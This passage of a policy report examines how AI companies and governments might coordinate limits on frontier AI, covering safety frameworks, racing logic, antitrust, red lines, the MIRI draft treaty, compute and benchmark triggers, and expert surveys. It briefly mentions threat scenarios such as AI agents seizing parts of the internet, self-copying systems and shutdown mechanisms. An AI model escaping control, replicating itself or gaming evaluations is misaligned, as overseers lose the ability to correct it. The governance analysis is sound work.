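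If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying its own model if necessary. If any competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

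The most likely kind of race may fall between these conditions. If several developers are close together and even one has poor safeguards, Anthropic has not promised to wait. The condition on rivals' safeguards also becomes harder to satisfy as the number of rivals grows. Suppose Anthropic is 90 percent sure that each of four rivals has good safeguards, and whether one does is independent of the others. It can then be only 66 percent sure that all four do, which is just below the two-thirds that a developer needs in the pause-or-race game.

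Suppose every company promised to adopt strong safeguards once it saw that all the others had. Each could wait for the others to go first without breaking its promise. The companies would still need a public event to start from, such as a common date or a ruling that all of them had met a standard.

OpenAI's policy allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition still permits a large reduction if the other developer's safeguards are weak enough.

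OpenAI's duty to announce that it has relaxed its rules is useful for coordination, because other developers would know about the change and could respond together. Google DeepMind's framework allows it to treat rivals' weak safeguards as one factor in its risk assessments without requiring a separate announcement, so those rivals might never learn that their conduct had changed its decision.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that the companies have concentrated on preventing disasters and neglected how they would respond together if prevention failed. He proposes that they exchange their "if-then" plans in advance, including how they would turn a warning into a decision. In August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI could have learned from such an exchange what each would do about a model that might be able to carry out major cyberattacks, although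 the exchange would not have made either company approve of the other's plan.

### Asking permission to coordinate

Competing AI companies take a legal risk if they discuss delaying new models. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they sell, and a joint delay could be treated as such an agreement even if its purpose was safety. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow how fast it improves its models. He asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies or grant a narrow exemption from antitrust law (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). In July, employees of AI companies had asked for a way to control the pace.

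Amodei feared that groups of AI agents working together could, within six to twelve months, take control of large parts of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He argued that companies should take enough time to make each model safe and let outside evaluators confirm that they had done so, but he did not call for them to stop. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly described pacing as "enough time" to meet reasonable standards rather than a fixed delay.

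"Enough time" is as vague as "adequate safeguards". One company could spend two weeks on a model and another could spend six months on a similar one, and both could say they had taken enough time. An antitrust exemption would let companies agree on a common standard, but it would not help them check whether others were meeting it or make breaking it less profitable.

Amodei's other proposal is about checking whether companies keep their commitments. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators desks, company laptops and nearly the same access as its own risk staff, and to let them publish their findings freely. If every leading developer did this and the evaluators used the same standard, their published findings could serve as public rulings that rivals can act on together. Much would depend on who chose the evaluators and whether a company could remove them after a bad report.

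Constantin points out that European law already requires much of what Amodei wants, and that Amodei's post did not mention this. The AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, including to companies that would never accept them voluntarily. But the duties do not include an agreement to slow down, so a developer can meet them while moving as fast as its tests allow.

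## Proposed international limits and what experts say of them

Rival countries need a limit they can state to one another if they are to slow down together. Campaigners, researchers and company leaders have proposed many, and they disagree about whether a short slogan or an exact number would work better.

### Slogans and numbers

One argument on the forum LessWrong applies Schelling's reasoning to AI policy. A policy that needs many supporters gets simpler as it spreads, until perhaps five words survive. People also bend it to suit themselves, as companies do when they lobby for exceptions. Supporters can stay united only if anyone who hears a distorted version can work out the original. "Shut it all down" passes that test, but "Shut it all down if a model shows unprompted deception" fails because people can dispute what counts as deception. A cap on training at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP fails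 for the reason Schelling gave about small nuclear weapons, since a cap at 10<sup>24</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> would be just as easy to justify.

The slogan doesn't define "it." The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian group most closely associated with the slogan, wants governments to halt research on systems smarter than people. That ban clearly wouldn't cover a phone's spelling correction, but much of what AI companies do is harder to classify. Governments would have to settle such cases to enforce a treaty.

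Slogans can also help parties converge on the wrong outcome. "We must beat China" is just as short, and it becomes truer as more people act on it, because American measures against China give the Chinese government a reason to race. Racing is also an equilibrium in the pause-or-race game, and a slogan can make it the focal one.

The same LessWrong argument supports a different policy, allowing only one organisation to build the most advanced AI. Each country that joined would give the others more reason to join. But everyone outside the organisation would need to know what they may not build. The suggested rule is a ban on training above some amount of compute, so the policy still needs the number that the slogan was meant to avoid.

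### Whether parties can make a line by agreeing on one

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), accepts that AI has no obvious natural threshold at which to set a limit. He thinks systems may become superintelligent gradually, without any moment that everyone notices, so governments should set a threshold themselves. Nuclear and aviation engineers work to targets such as a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. Segerie argues that making such a target ten times stricter or looser would hardly matter, because the benefit comes from having a target at all.

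He is right that agreement can make an arbitrary number stand out, as American lawmakers' repeated use of 10<sup>26</sup> suggests. But a nuclear regulator can close a plant on its own authority, so Hoffman and colleagues' argument is much less reassuring about a number that the United States and China would have to enforce on each other.

The risk is also hard to measure. To be 95 percent sure from the accident record alone that a reactor design met the 1-in-10,000 target, an inspector would need about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. Engineers instead list the ways a reactor can fail, estimate how often each part breaks, and combine the figures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to explain why this method transfers poorly to AI. Nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose system might fail,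 and some failures prevent their own detection. Two governments could therefore agree on the target and still produce risk estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand.

Segerie's stronger reply is that the treaty need not contain the technical definition. One line he suggests would forbid the release of any system that experts chosen by an international institution judged to have a "non-trivial" probability of killing everyone. The wording is very vague, but the panel would publish a yes-or-no verdict, and governments that accepted the panel as neutral could act on it together, as they could on an inspector's ruling.

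David Manheim, who writes about AI policy, objects to setting more limits that nobody will enforce, because he thinks each ignored limit weakens the next. He would rather governments gain the ability to monitor AI systems and shut them down if they later need to.

Some evidence supports his complaint. In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists meeting in Beijing proposed five red lines, one of which was that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which the company rated Critical for cyber ability. Governments did not treat this as a breach, but none had adopted the scientists' line or promised to respond, so we can infer little from this case about what happens when a government ignores its own line.

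### A call for lines and a ban on superintelligence

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Segerie helped to organise, appeared in September 2025 during the annual meeting of the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people urged governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers separately offered examples, including bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves without permission, but the signatories did not commit to any of them.

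Segerie has defended the broad text as a first step, with the choice of lines to follow. Its breadth probably did attract more signatures. But governments' interests conflict over which lines to choose, and the laboratory experiments on unequal payoffs suggest that coordination breaks down over such choices. In early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any lines and had only weeks left to meet the deadline.

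In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement with a more definite demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

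The proposed ban on superintelligence is easy to remember and names a kind of system rather than a point on a scale, which is why the idea spreads well. It works less well as a rule between rivals, because a developer can be sure that a system outperforms everyone at nearly everything only by building and testing it, which would already break the ban. Governments that wanted to stop in time would need an earlier limit, based on compute, research methods or test scores, and would again have to choose a point on a scale. They could also disagree about whether the condition for lifting the ban had been met. If 70 percent of scientists thought superintelligence safe, one government might call that a consensus and another might not.

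### What happens when the slogan becomes a treaty

In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft international agreement showing what "shut it down" might require. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, as well as further training of existing models that uses more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need monitoring. Countries would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI systems.

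The proposal therefore needed at least four numbers, although the group behind it is best known for a slogan that has none. The drafters chose numbers that support each other, though each is open to the objection that a value ten times higher or lower would be just as defensible. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a 16-chip cluster would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. To break the cap quickly, a developer would need many more chips, and an unregistered cluster of that size is a clear breach whatever it is computing.

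The cap is also far below the frontier, since even GPT-4 took more than ten times as much compute. A run slightly over the cap would gain a country little, so a rival that suspected one would have little reason to abandon the agreement. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests seems to have survived doubtful readings for a similar reason. But governments would have to give up a great deal, and the MIRI researchers acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

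The research ban is the weaker part of the agreement. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third every year, an ability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would fit under the cap in a little over four years, so the agreement has to stop training methods from improving. But a researcher can work out a better method with few or no chips, so inspectors would have to rely largely on interviews and whistleblowers. The boundary of the forbidden research is also unclear, since a faster way to run existing models might also reduce the compute needed for training.

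### The employees' letter and the plans that followed

In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not say when those tools should be used. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signatures on 28 July, and the letter's own page, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later listed 1,171.

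The letter sets no limit that a company could break. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, described its value when he signed, writing that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for ways to coordinate. Many employees may already have held this view privately. Once the names were public, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, each company could see that senior staff at its rivals held it too, and that the rivals could see the same. That could make it easier to open talks, but the companies would still have to work out what to agree on.

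Within about a week, AI Futures Project had published several candidates. Besides the temporary pause described earlier, its researchers suggested that companies spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research. Companies would have to publish all the code and results from the safety research, with limited exceptions, so auditors would not have to decide whether the work really was about safety. Publication would also remove most of the reason to hide capabilities research in that category. Few of the other proposals replace a disputed judgment with something rivals can check for themselves.

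Another option is a delay, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Judged by the five features, this is better than a cap on a share of compute, since a model is either old enough on a given day or not. The rule would need to specify whether the delay restarts when a company trains an old model a little further. An auditor would also have to distinguish staff's use of a model for AI research from their other uses of it.

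The researchers would ideally limit risk directly, for example by capping existential risk at 1 percent per company per month. A company that stayed exactly at the cap would run a risk of about 11 percent over a year and 45 percent over five. The one-year figure is more than a thousand times Segerie's example of 1 in 10,000 a year, so people who all favour a risk threshold can still differ widely on where to set it. AI Futures Project recognises that risk assessment is subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse it.

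Company leaders have since made their own proposals. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that on 30 November Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

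Amodei's delay and the nine-month version are the same kind of rule. If two groups arrived at it separately, that would be mild evidence that it stands out. The lengths differ, though, and there is no reason to choose 60 days over 90, or 90 over 270. Altman and Brockman's limit is harder to use because there is no accepted scale for how much more intelligent an AI system is than people.

VandeHei and Allen also write that the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, and that no new laws or real enforcement followed Amodei's first appeal that month. David Sacks objected that Amodei's latest plan, like Anthropic's draft bill, would favour large companies over start-ups.

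### Defining what to slow down

Any rule that restricts work on "capabilities" has to define the word. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way, and that still slows progress when companies relabel their work to evade it. They note that one very simple definition, counting everything an AI company does, would meet both requirements.

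They propose a more complicated restriction because a total one would also stop safety research and keep the public from using and learning about the models. In doubtful cases they would rather restrict harmless work than allow work that speeds up AI. If auditors found the definition too hard to apply, they would drop the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development. There is a good reason for each exemption, as there would have been for allowing gas only in defence in Schelling's example. But each exemption also gives companies and auditors another boundary to argue over.

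### A trigger at 205 points

The most exact proposal of late 2026, by ptd, would require 25 percent of compute to go to safety by the time AI reaches 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from models' results on many tests. In November the record was 174, set by Claude Fable 5.2, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

The figure of 205 rests on a comparison with nuclear power. ptd puts the damage from the worst nuclear disaster at $700 billion and that from the worst AI attack so far at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time scored 169. Matching the nuclear disaster would take seven or eight doublings of the damage. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, which puts the equivalent level between 203 and 208.

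ptd admits that the assumption about doubling is heavily simplified and inaccurate. If the disaster had cost half as much, the same method would have moved the trigger down by 5 points. Nobody working alone would be likely to arrive at 205, so the number could become focal only through publicity or agreement.

Unlike most of the other triggers, a limit set at an Epoch AI score of 205 would give every party the same figure, because Epoch publishes a single score for each model. But the score covers only the models that Epoch can test, so a company that kept its best system for internal research could pass 205 without anyone outside knowing.

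EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in one week of that month. Reaching the proposed 25 percent would mean a fourfold increase, or a sixfold increase if the rule applied to the company's total compute and research and development used 70 percent of that total. Even so, ptd calls the demand too weak for AI that is nearly able to outperform top experts, and defends it mainly as a precedent that companies might accept. Dean and Larsen's plan for audited compute disclosure would restrict capabilities research much more tightly.

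The table leaves out the Global Call and the employees' letter, because neither sets a limit.

| | Discreteness | Salience | Precision | Verifiability | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban on superintelligence** | Moderate | High | Low | Poor until the system exists | High |
| **MIRI draft** | Low for the caps, higher for unregistered clusters | Moderate | High for compute, low for research | Good for large clusters, poor for research | High if the research ban holds |
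| **Delay before using new models for AI research** | Moderate | Moderate for the idea, low for its length | Fairly high if retraining is covered | Good for an auditor inside the company | Moderate, since older models can still help |
| **Cap of 1 percent risk a month** | Low | Moderate | Low | Poor | High |
| **25 percent for safety at 205 points** | Low | Low | Moderate | Good for public models, poor for secret ones | Low, since capabilities research continues |

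### The United Nations and the Paris Call

Governments have mostly discussed institutions and methods, not limits. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission, endorsed the Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This is close to specifying a trigger and a response, but they named no thresholds. The United States and China did not sign.

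On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. He spoke at the end of a summit in Barbados, where participants called for more investment in AI in poorer countries and backed an initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). If governments take the full year, they will finish almost eleven months after the date in the Global Call.

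The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common ways to evaluate and verify risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) describes two UN bodies that could help: a Global Dialogue in which every country has a voice, and a scientific panel meant to give all countries the same evidence. The panel could help countries coordinate even without a treaty, because governments that read the same public finding have less need to guess what the others believe.

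Guterres did restate one actual limit, that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed the same principle in November 2024. It rules out a kind of act, most people can understand it immediately, and it requires little of either country, since neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war. But outsiders cannot inspect a nuclear command system to verify compliance. A government could also technically comply by leaving the final order to a person whose information came entirely from software.

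The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November, is the broadest recent text to include companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including the United Kingdom, France, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A day after the signing, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies and noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

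The signatories of Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) agreed on the need for "a clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework". They promised common evaluation methods, published results and better sharing of information about serious incidents. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves room to decide that an evaluation is inappropriate or disproportionate.

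One promise in the declaration is almost clear enough to serve as a limit. Developers undertake to build mechanisms that can shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. An evaluator could check whether a company has such a mechanism by asking to see it work. But the signatories did not say what would oblige a company to use it, and CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement.

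### What 166 experts thought of thresholds

Two studies asked experts directly about limits on AI. For the larger one, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 people in autumn 2024 and received answers from 166. Most of the invitations went to members of a network of AI experts from government, business, universities and civil society, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The rest went to AI researchers outside the network. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The survey defined a red line as an ability that is unacceptable whatever precautions the developer takes.

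| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Governments should be able to enforce thresholds | 1.46 |
| Companies should pause if a system crosses a red line | 1.27 |
| Thresholds should be internationally harmonised | 1.14 |
| There should be red lines | 1.01 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
| Some thresholds should be based on training compute | 0.28 |
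| There should be a single training compute threshold | −0.53 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts rated the statement on verifiability highest of all 98. They cared much less about whether a limit is numerical, and nearly a third had no opinion on that. This fits the record of arms control, where parties argued most about limits they could not check.

The experts were more divided on the statement about training compute than on any other. A 64 to 36 split between people who somewhat agreed and people who somewhat disagreed would produce almost exactly the average and spread that Schuett and colleagues report. On whether compute should help select systems for closer scrutiny, people from the private sector averaged −0.17 and everyone else averaged 0.79. Only about 25 of those who gave their sector worked in private companies, so the size of that gap is uncertain.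 Its direction still matters because companies would have to keep to the limit.

The experts also wanted different red lines for different abilities, and capability thresholds at several levels. Tailored rules would cover more dangers than one crude rule, but rivals would have many more lines to agree on and monitor. The survey had no question about this trade-off.

Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and they warn that their questions may have suggested that thresholds are. People who think the whole approach is mistaken could still have agreed that thresholds, if they exist, should be verifiable. In a separate public consultation, 45 participants could answer more freely, and most of those who discussed compute thresholds wanted other types of threshold alongside them.

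### Why a concrete line can miss its target

For the other, smaller study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. The participants included current and former staff of the leading AI companies, academics, and a few people from other firms and non-profit groups. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

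The researchers agreed about the danger but were split on whether governments should set red lines for automated AI research, and even supporters saw problems. One participant, a forecaster, said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent.

A limit might be meant to prevent AI from improving itself faster than people can follow. A ban on "self-improving AI" would be impossible to apply, because programmers have long used software to make other software faster. A rule that no model may score above 80 percent on a particular test of research skills would be easy to apply. But a model might score above 80 percent and be useless in a real laboratory, or score lower and still speed up research by writing code. Companies would also have a reason to keep the score low once it had consequences.

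The forecaster's point is a serious difficulty for AI, though it doesn't hold for every kind of limit. "No nuclear explosions in the atmosphere" is concrete and very close to the harm people wanted to stop, since the explosion itself produces the fallout. With automated research, the harm would come at the end of a long process, so a concrete limit has to prohibit some earlier step that might not lead to it. An explicit ban on using AI for any AI research would come closest to the nuclear limit, but AI companies would find it extremely costly because they already use models throughout their work.

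Other participants worried about enforcement and timing. One from a leading company thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". Another warned that drawing a line too early would block useful work, and drawing it too late would leave governments without a usable limit when they needed one. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which is close to Schelling's reason for preferring a crude rule to a fair one.

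Almost all the participants favoured transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed limits. Mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research would let governments decide later, with better information. They would also help make a later limit workable, since rivals need to know about each other's progress. But the reports would not specify when to stop, and governments that had read the same report could still respond differently.

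### What opinion data can show

Neither group was a random sample. Field and colleagues found ten of their 25 participants through recommendations and professional contacts. Even in a random sample of 25 people, an even split would be compatible with about 30 to 70 percent support in the wider field. Field alone developed the themes from the transcripts, and the team used an AI system to sort participants' positions. The interviews are much better evidence of which objections researchers raise than of how many hold them. Both studies predate the incidents and company pauses of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

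Surveys can help identify which proposals will meet resistance, and from whom, but not whether parties would comply with a limit, because respondents give up nothing by agreeing with it. The chief executives who now ask for limits are in a somewhat similar position until a law takes effect or a rival accepts the same terms.

Both studies also asked people which limits they favoured themselves. Mehta and colleagues' experiment showed that people may answer quite differently when trying to match a partner. To look for a focal point among limits on AI, researchers would have to ask American and Chinese officials separately which limit they expect the other side to name, and most of them could name a limit that few of them liked best.
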